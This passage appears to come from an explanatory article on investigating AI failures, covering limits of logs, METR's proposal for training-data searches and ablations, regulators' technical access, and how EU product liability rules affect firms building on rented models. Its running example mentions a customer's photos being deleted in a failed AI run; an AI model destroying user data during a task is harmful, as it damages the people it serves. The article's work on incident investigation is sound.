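Logs can't replace access to the model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the main model under other conditions because OpenAI had made it inaccessible after the incident. A firm that rents a model faces the same problem when the provider retires that model. The firm can run its replays soon after a failure or negotiate continued access to old versions.

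Explaining some failures requires evidence from training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and suggests ablations that remove parts of the data to see how behaviour changes. Normally, only a provider can run such experiments. The Commission has more power than a customer here, because rules in force since August 2026 set out how providers must give it technical access to their models.

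An integrator has no equivalent right under the product liability directive. The directive's disclosure rules apply between the claimant and the defendant, so if the customer with the deleted photos sues only the software firm, those rules don't require the model provider to disclose anything. National procedural rules may help the firm get the provider's records. Otherwise, the firm needs a contract, signed before anything goes wrong, that requires the provider to preserve and share the records of a failed run.
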